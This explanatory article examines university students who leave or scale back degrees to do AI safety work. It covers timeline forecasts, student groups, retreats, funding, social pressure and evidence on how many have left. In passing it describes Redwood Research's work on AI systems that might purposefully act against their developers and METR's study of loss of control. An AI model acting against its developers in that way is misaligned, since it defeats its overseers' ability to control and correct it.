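# Career pressure on students to drop their plans for AI safety work

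## AI safety careers, student groups and timeline forecasts

Some university students and recent graduates have left their degrees, turned down graduate school or abandoned other careers to work on AI safety, because they or the people around them expect very capable AI within a few years. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives free career advice, estimates that only a few thousand people work in the field. Its staff are most concerned about AI systems that seek power for goals of their own, small groups that use AI to seize control, and AI that helps someone make a biological weapon.

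Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. An engineer who tests whether a chatbot follows its instructions works on alignment. AI safety also includes work outside alignment, such as a lawyer drafting rules for reporting AI accidents. Press reports often treat the two terms as synonyms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing, analysis and programming. Definitions vary. Some writers require AGI to match people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In its strategy, 80,000 Hours writes of systems that can do "the most economically valuable cognitive tasks", which seems an easier standard to meet. A person's timeline is their forecast of when AGI will arrive, or of when AI will automate most remote work. Someone with "short timelines" expects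 this within about five years. Two people who define AGI differently can give dates ten years apart while expecting the technology to develop in much the same way.

Timeline forecasts matter to students because an American PhD can take six years. A student who expects AI to take over AI research in three years may see the PhD as training for work that people will no longer do by graduation. A forecast of around mid-century leaves time for the PhD and a good part of a career afterwards. Some insiders at AI companies foresee automated AI research within a few years, while panels of experts give far later dates. 80,000 Hours writes "likely by 2040" and "potentially much sooner", and explains in a note that it chose conservative wording to keep the page from going out of date.

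### How a student meets the field

Many AI safety clubs grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. A university group is a student club for AI safety or EA, and outside donors often fund it. The organiser is usually a student, who is sometimes paid.

People who build university groups say the groups are the usual way into AI safety work. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal for new student founders, cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. But the survey covered people already in the field, not students who attended one meeting and then did something else, so it doesn't measure how often joining a group leads to a career. The Initiative also counts groups at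 only 37 of the top 100 American universities, so many students never encounter one.

In July 2023, the Anchorage Daily News described how this worked at Stanford. Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old organiser, had emailed student lists offering free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. The introduction led to a student-run seminar for course credit, and about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the time the article appeared. Members of such clubs joined reading groups, received free copies of books like *The Precipice* (on risks of human extinction) and studied recent alignment papers. The clubs also taught machine learning and helped members find jobs.

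A few students start earlier. In *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street*, Evan Osgood describes the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme that picked 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants in 2022. He spent 12 days in Berkeley playing betting games and attending lectures, some of them about the threat from superintelligent AI, and came away convinced that alignment was a serious problem. He is now an undergraduate at Penn and does AI safety research with a professor there, which shows that a student can join the field early and stay enrolled.

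Much of the money for this came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that gives on behalf of several donors, chiefly Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains. A few months earlier, it had handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and places people in the field. Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship gives organisers mentors and money for their groups' expenses, and some graduate students can also get a stipend, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Kairos reported in 2026 that the programme had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

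The next step after a reading group is a retreat or conference. Kairos runs the Global Challenges Project, a series of short residential workshops, and planned six between June and November 2026 with about 30 people at each. Its staff believe such workshops are the best way they know to get people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full time. Kairos is judging its own programme and published no comparison to support this view, but the view indicates that staff expect participants' plans to change at this stage.

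Students also get advice from outside the group, including from 80,000 Hours, which offers one-to-one calls, a podcast, videos and a job board. Its website is for people aged 18 to 45, but mostly addresses the younger end of that range. One assumption in its strategy document is that younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things. 80,000 Hours began concentrating on AI with *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), in which the staff called it plausible that companies would develop AGI within a decade.

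The next step is research under a mentor. SPAR, a part-time programme run by Kairos, is the less demanding option. It is open to undergraduates and requires no research experience. Most projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, and a student can fit the lighter ones around a normal timetable. Research fellowships are more demanding, with paid, mentored work lasting some months. One of the best known is run by MATS, a nonprofit, and lasts 12 weeks, with a stipend, housing and meals. The next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, which overlaps with the spring term at most American universities, so enrolled students who get in will probably need to make an arrangement with their university. Admission is hard to get. Applicants write long answers and sit a reasoning test, and those in the main technical track who get further take a coding assessment of three to five hours before mentors choose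 whom to accept. People who aren't ready for this sometimes spend months studying on their own, often unpaid, which the field calls upskilling.

The jobs at the end of the route are at AI companies, in government and at nonprofits. Three of the nonprofits come up often:

- Redwood Research develops ways to manage AI systems that might purposefully act against their developers, work that Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* calls "AI control".
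- METR studies the most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.
- The Center for AI Safety, under its director Dan Hendrycks, does research on the risks of AI and tries to bring them to public attention.

The Seeding Initiative says it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Kairos estimates that its most promising people take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. "Most promising" here means roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. A student who hears the short figure without this qualification will misjudge their own chances.

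Most of this happens outside university departments, partly for historical reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how most academics long dismissed alignment as a fringe concern, while researchers who took it seriously set up their own training programmes and published on their own forums. (Transformer covers AI, and Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.) The other reason was speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. That person could easily conclude that there is no time for a doctorate either. Academic interest has since grown. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and computer science departments now attract plenty of students who want to work on it.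 Students who would rather learn the subject within a degree have a better chance of doing so than they did ten years ago.

### What "dropping plans" can mean

People use "dropped out for AI safety" loosely. The phrase can cover any of these, in rough order from mildest to most drastic:

1. Choosing an easier major, so as to have more hours for a group or for AI safety research.
2. Cutting coursework while staying enrolled, by taking fewer classes or by putting less into them.
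3. Finishing a first degree and skipping the PhD that was going to follow it.
4. Taking a leave of absence, which pauses the degree and keeps the right to return.
5. Withdrawing from the degree, with no such right.
6. Quitting a job, sometimes with nothing but upskilling to go to.

The order won't hold for everyone. An engineer with savings who quits a job may risk less than a second-year student who withdraws. Skipping a PhD looks mild because a person can apply again later, but someone with short timelines doesn't expect to have that chance.

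The distinction between taking leave and withdrawing is the easiest to miss. 34th Street Magazine reports that by 2024 every former organiser of Penn's EA club had either graduated or taken a leave of absence "to do AI safety". Graduates have completed their degrees and students on leave can return, so the group may not include any dropouts. Kairos writes that many more people are making "highly risky" moves into the field, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs for accelerated upskilling. It gives no numbers and doesn't say whether "dropping out" includes taking leave.

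Students can also change career plans without giving up their degrees. Hazem Hassan, who revived the Penn club, had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income, but was considering AI safety instead when he spoke to 34th Street Magazine. Mukobi finished his Stanford degree and went on to a master's in computer science.

### Information, encouragement, pressure and the student's own decision

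Stories about these students also tend to run together four different things.

Giving information means telling a student what a forecaster expects, what a job involves or when fellowship applications close, and the student can carry on as before. Encouragement adds a recommendation or makes one choice easier, for example with a grant or an introduction to an employer. Social pressure makes it harder to say no, because the student may lose a friend's respect or a place in the group, or feel they have let humanity down. People can create this pressure without meaning to. A student's own decision may follow information, encouragement, pressure or private reasoning, and it is still the student's own if somebody encouraged it.

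Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that the club's stated aim was simply to introduce students to ideas. She found this hard to do without "making a normative claim" that they ought to choose careers to match. She quit, partly because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt. Lin was describing her experience as an organiser, and her account doesn't show that any member felt pushed.

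Pressure is harder to see from outside, since telling it from encouragement requires knowing what the student stood to lose by refusing, and first-person accounts often leave that out. Samuel Ratnam, another former Atlas fellow, lives in what he calls an "AI safety group house". According to Transformer, a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area will almost always have close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same offices or at the leading AI companies. Many people enjoy living like this, and it isn't coercion, but a person whose housemates and prospective employers all share one view of the next five years has more to lose by disagreeing than someone who read the same forecast alone.

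Hassan, by contrast, had no organiser pressing him. When he arrived at Penn, he joined the EA club's online chat and found nobody there. He read the movement's forums by himself, and though they are full of encouragement, a 2025 paper on forecasts of AI catastrophe moved him most. According to the magazine, even the sceptical forecasters in it gave a 7.6% chance of disaster by 2100, or about one in 13. Hassan asked himself whether moving the odds to one in 13.1 would be worth a career, and decided that it obviously would. His argument supports changing careers, but it has no deadline before 2100, so it applies equally to someone who finishes a degree first. Finishing the degree would look like a delay only if the date were much nearer.

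## Students who left or thought of leaving, and how many there are

Other students had a much nearer date in mind, and some left university because of it. Only a few have explained their decision publicly or to a reporter. Nobody has counted the rest nationally, and the one local estimate is much smaller than readers of the press coverage would expect.

### The known cases

In November 2022 a Stanford student announced in a forum post that they were dropping out. They had taken alignment seriously for about a year, believed little time was left, and had recently been crying about it at night. They said they had "something that looks like a plan" but didn't describe it. Most of the post was about the field's habit of hinting to newcomers that they might never be good enough, which the student suspected was a cause of burnout.

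One reader, a machine learning specialist, asked whether the student was sure. This reader wrote that the wish for a drastic change can come from depression or from being on the wrong course, so it would be wise to talk to relatives and the university's support staff first. A job offer might change that advice, but the student hadn't mentioned one. It was also a bad week to look for one, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed and the leaders of its Future Fund, a big source of money for AI safety projects, had resigned. Another reader expected funding to stay scarce for months.

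It is also unclear from "I'm dropping out" whether the student withdrew, took leave or changed their mind after reading the replies. Still, the post shows that at least one person was ready to leave a leading university for alignment work before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

Almost three years later, on 6 August 2025, Forbes reported on Harvard and MIT students who were leaving because they feared superintelligent AI. The best-known of them is Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. Landymore's Futurism article, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, repeats what she told Forbes: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She expected the way people were building AGI to lead to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. By the time of the interview she was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had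 no plans to return to MIT. Landymore adds that she had hoped to meet other people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed.

A post on a personal blog, *No Fate But What We Make*, gives 2024 as the year Blair left. If that is right, she had completed at most three semesters. A four-year degree begun in 2023 would end in spring 2027, so the graduation she was worried about is still months away.

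The same blog post describes Adam Kaufman, who was studying physics and computer science at Harvard and left to work full time at Redwood Research on preventing "deceptive" behaviour by AI systems. Kaufman seems to have left for a particular job. It is less clear whether Blair did, because Landymore reports where she was working in August 2025 but not whether she had that job when she left MIT. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to copy them, because leaving with a job already arranged is less risky than leaving first and looking for one afterwards.

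Forbes also spoke to Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club and had already graduated. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy perhaps five or six. He argued that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year lost from a short career. His argument was about lost working time, whereas Blair was afraid she would die before finishing college.

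Jurković stayed. He has since written that he would probably have left by his third year to study or work on AI safety full time, but as an international student he needed a bachelor's degree to remain in the United States. To keep his workload light, he ruled out majoring in computer science or statistics, which had time-consuming requirements, and designed his own major through a Harvard department that allows this. He also avoided nearly all time-consuming courses except clearly useful ones such as linear algebra. He spent the time he saved on supervised research, part-time AI safety work and building up the field. He estimates that his choice of major alone freed hundreds of hours. He now thinks he went slightly too far and wishes he had taken more advanced statistics, which his work requires.

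When he started at Harvard, his median estimate was that AGI was 20 years away. By his final year the estimate had fallen to three years, and after he graduated it rose to five. A student who withdrew because of the three-year estimate would soon have seen it rise by two years, half the length of a degree.

A Canadian computer science graduate who responded to Jurković's account also wondered whether working directly on alignment would have been a better use of the time. The graduate found much of the mathematics valuable and the computer science much less so, but leaving would have been hard to explain to relatives who saw no immediate danger from AI. People who finish their degrees with such doubts don't make news, and nobody knows how common they are.

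### A student who was leaving by degrees

The fullest account from someone still deciding whether to drop out is by a computer science student in Atlanta. In 2026, shortly before starting second year, the student published a long list of arguments for and against leaving and asked readers for their views.

The student objected to treating enrolment as a yes-or-no matter and instead rated their university effort as a percentage, where 100% was the most academic work they could manage and 0% was dropping out. They rated their first semester at about 65%, which they considered average. Their effort fell to about 40% in the second semester, as organising and AI safety work took priority over courses. They expected about 15%, or roughly one class, for the coming semester.

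The numbers are the student's own impressions, but they affect the comparison between staying and leaving. The student reasoned that someone who would give classes only 10% or 15% of their effort gives up much less learning by leaving than someone who is fully engaged. The argument is weaker because the student had chosen to put in so little effort. Someone who drifts from 65% to 15% and then concludes that university is teaching them little is partly responsible for that, and could go back to 65% instead. The first-year curriculum was also, as the student conceded, mostly general requirements and introductory computer science, so it was a poor guide to later years.

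The student's main reasons for leaving included short timelines, the quality of the teaching, and the sections, exams and problem sets that got in the way of projects. Location also mattered, since much of the field is based around Berkeley and Washington, DC. The reasons for staying were the student's age and existing responsibilities, and the worry that one year of fairly easy courses was little preparation for a very hard problem.

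The student had no particular job lined up, only some kind of generalist role in mind. One of their main reasons to leave university was a belief in short timelines, which they described as "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to think about properly before deciding. One reader suggested switching to an easier major, spending perhaps 15 hours a week on it and keeping the degree as insurance in case AI develops more slowly. The student meant to decide by the end of the autumn semester of 2026, so the outcome isn't known yet.

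One more case is often grouped with these, though it may not belong. An undergraduate due to finish in 2028 asked other effective altruists online about leaving college because of AI. The student later explained that they were worried about computer science in particular, because ChatGPT already seemed to be the better programmer and too many graduates would soon be competing for too few entry-level jobs. A student can have this fear about employment without any interest in preventing catastrophe. One reply strongly discouraged dropping out without an excellent alternative, partly because a degree may become a more valuable signal to employers once AI can help any applicant do well on a work test.

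### About ten in Boston

Jurković gives what seems to be the only estimate. He says around 10 students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years. He writes that the number has been rising slowly, and he expects many more over the next few years. He also says that more than 100 students in the area are considering work on AI safety.

He was in a good position to know, because he belonged to a close group of friends who were all trying to get into the field, and he writes that friends would ask him whether to drop out. But ten is one person's round figure, with no published list of names. He could easily have missed a student who left quietly, or one at a Boston university where he had no friends. Blair and Kaufman both studied in the area and are probably among the ten, so adding them to that figure would count them twice.

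The estimate also mixes people who withdrew with people who took leave. If most of the ten were on leave, the number who withdrew could be two or three. Jurković also counts people who left "because of AGI", a wider group than those who left to work on AI safety. A student who expected AGI soon and wanted to work at a company building it would also fit his description.

The share of interested students who left is probably lower than one in ten, the figure obtained by dividing the 10 who left by the roughly 100 who are interested now. Those 10 left over three years, during which other students became interested, graduated or moved on to something else. The right denominator is everyone who was seriously interested at any point in those years. Nobody has published that number, but it must be larger than the current one unless hardly anybody graduated or lost interest.

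Scaling the figure up to the whole country would be worse. Jurković calls Boston's student community arguably the most successful of its kind in the world, so an average university group will have had fewer departures, and many groups will have had none. Departures elsewhere include the leaves of absence at Penn and the risky moves that Kairos mentions but doesn't count. A national total in the dozens over several years would fit this evidence, as would a somewhat higher or lower one.

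### How a few students became an "exodus"

Ten people in three years is three or four a year, out of the many thousands of undergraduates at Harvard and MIT. Some accounts make the number sound much larger. Hooper, in an opinion post on the Times of Israel's blog site, writes of an "exodus" of students for whom a degree no longer makes sense. He links to the Forbes report as his evidence, and the student he names is Blair. *No Fate But What We Make* describes "a rare dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT, and its students are Blair and Kaufman, again from Forbes. All three pieces rely on the same set of interviews, and Blair appears in each, so they are not independent evidence of a trend.

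Blair and Kaufman are real cases, but the Forbes interviews are evidence only about the people interviewed, and neither blog post adds another student. A claim that dozens left in a single year would need another source, because Jurković's estimate for Boston, where the best-known cases come from, is about a tenth of that rate or slightly more. Forbes also quoted a critic, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called AGI within five years "extremely unlikely" and human extinction far-fetched. Hooper mentions sceptics too, but only after telling readers that the belief behind the departures isn't fringe.

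Start-ups also make these students harder to count. Landymore introduces Blair's story by noting that many college students are dropping out to join AI start-ups, and presents her as someone who left for a more alarming reason. Both groups are students, often good programmers, who leave early because of AI, so they can look identical in a university's records. But someone who leaves to found a company is usually trying to build a product before somebody else does, while Blair and Kaufman took nonprofit jobs meant to make AI less dangerous. A headline about "students dropping out over AI" could refer to either group. The start-up founders may well be the larger one, but nobody can say by how much because Landymore gives no number for "many".

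Some people will be hard to classify, such as a student who joins a large AI company to work on alignment or starts a company that sells safety testing. A careful count would group people by the work they left to do, and put those who left without a job in a separate category.

### Worry about jobs and worry about extinction

Writers often cite a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates when they want to show that the students who left are part of a larger trend. Most of the survey was about everyday matters. Almost 90% of the students used generative AI, and for about a quarter it had begun to replace office hours and assigned reading. Half worried that AI would hurt their job prospects, and half also worried that it would increase economic inequality. In answer to a separate question, 40% agreed that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority as urgent as pandemics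 and nuclear war.

*No Fate But What We Make* overstates the last of these figures by ten percentage points. It reports that half of Harvard undergraduates consider extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war, when only a minority do. The author seems to have used the figure for jobs, or perhaps the one for inequality. The error also confuses students' worries about finding work after graduation with their fear of extinction.

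Even the correct 40% is weak evidence about dropping out. A student can agree that governments should take a risk seriously without changing any plans, and many people think the same about nuclear war without leaving university to work on arms control. Forty per cent of the 326 respondents is about 130 students, while Jurković's count of students who left, for the whole Boston area over three years, is around 10. If the survey is anywhere near representative of Harvard, hardly any of the students who say they take the risk seriously have left because of it.

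Two other surveys linked to Harvard are easy to confuse with this one. The Harvard Youth Poll, described in GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?*, is a national poll of young Americans, most of whom have no connection to the university. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

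| Who answered | Number | On jobs | On extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 326 | Half concerned about their job prospects | 40% want it treated as urgently as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Americans aged 18 to 29 (GovTech) | 2,040 | 59% see AI as a threat to their prospects: 26% major, 33% minor | – |
| People at a Harvard talk on AI extinction (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | 89 | – | 96% agree that reducing the risk should be a priority |

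The most dramatic figures come from the talk, after which the median attendee put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 70%. But people who attend a talk on human extinction are already more interested in the subject than most, and these attendees had just heard the case for taking the risk seriously. Comparing their answers with the 40% therefore doesn't show that opinion at Harvard shifted between 2024 and 2026.

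The job figures have a similar problem when stories about AI safety cite them. In the Youth Poll, more young people saw AI as a threat to their prospects than saw outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%) as one. This helps explain why an undergraduate might have second thoughts about a computer science degree, but it does little to explain why someone would leave to work at Redwood Research.

The newest figures are also about jobs. In *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*, published on 28 September, Stillman (2026) reported on a survey published that summer and wrote that many young people were switching majors because of what AI might do to their futures. The one-in-three figure could soon be cited alongside Blair's case, but a student who moves from accounting to nursing to stay employable is planning for a long career, which is almost the opposite of what Blair did.

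News coverage from September and early October 2026 doesn't seem to name any new student who left for AI safety work, or to include a count more recent than Jurković's. This is only weak evidence that departures have stopped or slowed, because news reports can come long after a student leaves. Forbes reported on Blair about a year after she left, and a student who took leave at the start of this semester may not have made it public yet.

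## Who encourages students to change plans, and by what means

The students who left have explained their reasons at some length but said little about who encouraged them. Most of the evidence of this comes from people who ran university groups or went to their retreats and later wrote about it. They describe organisers steering newcomers towards AI safety by recommending programmes, paying for travel and showing approval. None describes an organiser telling an undergraduate to quit a degree.

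### What organisers advise

The most detailed account is Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), which he published after resigning as president of Columbia University's EA group. He had both received advice and given it. In the last week of an introductory course he was leading, he asked the participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose global health, two chose AI safety and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI. He pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and the group's advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two examine how they had reached their view.

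Some readers thought he was too hard on the two students. One asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can call climate change the most important problem. Another said that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that a better test was whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words. These are fair objections to his view of the students, but they don't affect his statement that he gave his time to the people who had named AI safety.

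Organisers get advice too. Crystal Lin, the former Toronto co-president, told 34th Street Magazine that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, gave her club grants and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y". When Hazem Hassan asked online for help reviving the Penn club, one respondent called such a group a "force multiplier" for producing "value-aligned, high-agency kids". Hassan justifies running the club in a similar way, saying he can do more good by convincing others than by changing only his own career, though he also wants the club to be fun.

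The AI Safety Seeding Initiative is looking for capable students at universities that have no AI safety group, and its founders want to "convince them to start a university group". They ask readers to refer any sharp student who is interested in AI safety, and to "have a low bar". They admit that organising takes a lot of time and offer to do some of the early work themselves.

All this advice is about what to join or apply for next, and students can follow it while staying enrolled. Advice about quitting is much rarer, and most public examples, such as the online replies to the students at Stanford and in Atlanta, urge caution. In a similar exchange, someone who wanted to start a company asked whether alignment was so important that they should force themselves through a machine learning PhD. One person encouraged them to test their fit with a course and some research problems. Another advised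 against forcing anything and said it was fine to be undecided until their late twenties.

Nikola Jurković came closest to making a public case for leaving college when he told Forbes that each year there is a year lost from a short career. But he was making a general argument to a reporter, and he had finished his own degree.

Kairos's staff now expect young people to start contributing sooner than they used to, mainly because those people feel more urgency, and their examples include dropping out of university. They say the faster results have made them "significantly more eager to support early-career talent". Kairos doesn't say it recommends dropping out, but its staff have a reason to be pleased when somebody does, which a student asking them for advice should bear in mind.

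Banerjee's post and the replies to it, the Washington Post's 2023 report on campus groups, the Penn magazine feature and the Kairos announcement contain no documented case of anyone advising a student to drop their plans and work on AI safety. These sources draw on too few people to show that it never happens. Nobody asked those people whether it had, and a student who took such advice and was happy with the result would have no reason to complain. People are also more careful on a public forum than in a private conversation. An organiser can also influence members without giving any advice. When every former leader of the Penn club had either graduated or taken leave for AI safety, younger students could see that leaving was normal.

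### Retreats

Banerjee had been involved in EA for three months when he travelled, at somebody else's expense, to a conference and then a retreat in San Francisco. He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations. At the retreat he felt lost, because people kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about. He would nod and sometimes say "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Several months later, after rereading criticisms of the movement, he decided he had been "duped".

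His explanation is mostly about time. A student who hears a surprising claim on campus can look up the counterarguments that evening or ask a professor. At a five-day retreat the point is to talk to people, so reading papers alone would waste the trip. Disagreeing with the organisers in an unfamiliar place is also uncomfortable. The newcomer therefore takes the claims on trust for the time being and believes them by the end of the week, so any later reading has to overcome that belief.

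The number of people who agree adds to the pressure. Agreement among thirty people is good evidence for a conclusion if they reached it separately, but much weaker evidence if they have read the same essays and spent the week talking to each other. A newcomer can't easily tell which is the case.

One reader said the description matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly". Another had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Its workshops used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. This reader had always thought the method risky, but acceptable because the workshops taught people how to think and didn't push any conclusion about AI. They were alarmed to hear that groups were using the same kind of setting to win people over to one cause.

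Jessica McCurdy, whom CEA (2023) lists as the leader of its university groups team, defended retreats in her reply. She apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's events, and agreed that results vary a lot, but she rejected the idea that retreats work by disabling people's judgement. She wrote that students rarely have time to think about big questions in an ordinary week, and that at a retreat they meet people who have changed their lives in response to those questions. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she doesn't regret going. She was also glad to have friends at home who could argue with what she had heard.

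McCurdy and Banerjee largely agree that meeting people at a retreat who have changed careers makes a change seem possible. This is useful to someone who would be good at the work, but a change will seem just as possible to someone who wouldn't be, and that person needs their friends at home more.

A volunteer who teaches CEA's introductory course online had the chance to start a group in Cyprus but decided against it, partly from fear that everyone in it would drift towards the same cause. Online participants have no community to impress, and the volunteer says some go on to AI safety while others choose climate change, pandemic prevention or founding a charity. This isn't a proper test, because people who sign up for an online course may differ from those who join a campus group, but it suggests that the setting, as well as the syllabus, affects which cause people choose.

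### Approval

After the retreat, Banerjee found that people "socially rewarded" him for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety. (Longtermists give great weight to the interests of people in the far future.) Nobody asked him why he believed it, but when he later said that he might not be a longtermist and didn't prioritise AI safety, people expected him to explain himself.

Another student, who had helped restart a university club, reported an "almost identical experience". Members who put AI safety first seemed to get more recognition from senior people, more contacts and more funding. The student felt sure they could get money from CEA by lying about their priorities, but refused and eventually left the club. A different reader had met a new member who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause. When the reader asked about their own priority, the member said it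 was mental health and seemed guilty about it.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, wrote one of the sympathetic replies. He had also felt "social pressure to have particular beliefs", including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think differently if he had ended up among different people. He offered two explanations for this pressure. To someone who thinks the end of the world is imminent, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". Also, an organiser who wants the group to succeed can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

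The first of these explanations would apply in any group where most people have short timelines, however kind they are. MacAskill's account is harder to dismiss than a disappointed former member's, because he helped build the movement and still thought AI safety needed far more resources. He added that leading researchers are often less certain than the general mood suggests. A student who defers to that mood may therefore end up more confident than the experts.

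Several readers reported the opposite. They said senior effective altruists had questioned them closely about why they were worried about AI, and took them less seriously if they agreed for sloppy reasons. One of them suspected that the unearned approval came mainly from group leaders and other students. McCurdy's reply fits this. She wrote that the most common reason her team turned down a group was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. CEA was evidently trying to screen such people out.

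An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of what Banerjee described, and suggested that his post should have been called "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". Banerjee says that he knows Columbia best and other groups only through conversations with organisers at selective American universities. But the Waterloo group ran no introductory course, paid no salaries and spent its time on projects such as a cheap air purifier. It wasn't trying to convert anyone, so it may have avoided these problems because it didn't use the practices he criticises.

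Banerjee suspects that he overestimates how much the people leading the courses influence anyone, because those who become deeply involved probably held similar views already. If so, the students in a group could all prioritise AI safety because those who didn't went elsewhere. He thinks this happens too. Students who care most about global health or animals may conclude that the group has no place for them, and each year the remaining members become more alike. *Bad omens in current community building*, one of the criticisms he had reread, describes why its author and several friends never joined, and argues that the recruiting methods often drive away the people EA needs most.

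Groups' responsibility for students' decisions depends partly on whether they change students' plans or mainly gather people who were already worried about AI, some of whom would have changed their plans anyway. Kairos believes its programmes do change careers, citing surveys taken before and after them and the many participants who had no contact with other AI safety programmes. Kairos has an interest in taking the credit, and it hasn't published the before-and-after comparison. Still, an organisation that takes credit for career changes can't easily deny any influence over the bad ones.

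A club's approval of a student may soon reach other organisations. Kairos is piloting a database that organisations can use to share information about programme participants and job applicants they consider promising. It requires consent, and people can see their profiles and opt out. The database should spare good candidates many repeated applications. Students with doubts might also hesitate to voice them to somebody who can recommend them to a dozen employers, though nobody has reported this happening.

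### Friends and housemates

Friends can do much of this without any programme. In a circle like Jurković's at Harvard, they can hold each other to applications by asking whether they've sent the form and offering to read a draft. This helps somebody who wants a fellowship but keeps putting off the paperwork. But somebody who is having second thoughts then has to either apply anyway or explain to their friends why they haven't.

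Samuel Ratnam told 34th Street Magazine that he became "AI safety-pilled" at Non-Trivial, a programme for high-school students that offers scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. He said the worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", but he soon went back as a facilitator and remembers trying to have the same effect on new participants. He isn't complaining, and he now does alignment research.

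How much a student risks by disagreeing depends on their friends. Banerjee planned to keep spending time with the Columbia organisers after he resigned. The student who had restarted a club became "basically fully estranged" from it and was sorry, because they had enjoyed everybody's company. Banerjee thinks it is a bad sign if people fear that a friendship will suffer once they stop seeming impactful. None of these accounts links the loss of friends to a decision about a degree, but a student whose friends, housemates and referees are the same people would have good reason to worry about losing them.

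### Paid organisers

A July 2023 Washington Post article on these campus groups, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that a new Open Philanthropy fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for their group's expenses. According to the article, Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight rogue AI.

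*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) opened an online discussion of the newspaper's report, and Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied there. He wrote that the half billion dollars in the report was roughly all of the funder's spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5% of it had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. That could still be up to $25 million, which is a lot for student activities. He gave one American group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a yearly retreat. He also said that the $80,000 was a full-time rate, which a student might get by taking a gap year to organise in an expensive city, and that most organisers received much less.

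Gertler meant this to show how rare the top rate was, but it also means Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a student a full salary to interrupt a degree. A gap year normally ends with a return to university, so this isn't the same as paying someone to drop out. But for a student considering leave, the fellowship could remove the biggest practical obstacle.

The terms changed over the next few years:

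| Scheme | US undergraduates | Other organisers in the US | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $45,000–80,000 a year, reduced in proportion for part-time work | $60,000–95,000 a year, reduced in the same way | Commonly $2,000–40,000 a year |
| Open Philanthropy, later terms | $21–27 an hour part-time | $25–32 an hour part-time | Commonly $2,000–40,000 a year |
| Kairos' Pathfinder, from 2025 | No stipend advertised | Some graduate students can get a stipend | $500 to start, then an agreed budget |

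Most of the organisers Open Philanthropy funded worked 15 hours a week or less. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks of term would have earned roughly $9,500 to $12,000 under the later terms. The 2023 rates come to about $10,000 to $18,000 for the same hours, assuming a full-time year of 2,000 hours. This was well paid for a campus job; one reader of Banerjee's post recalled that Haverford College, near Philadelphia, paid student workers $9 to $10 an hour. Full-time organisers on the later terms started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month.

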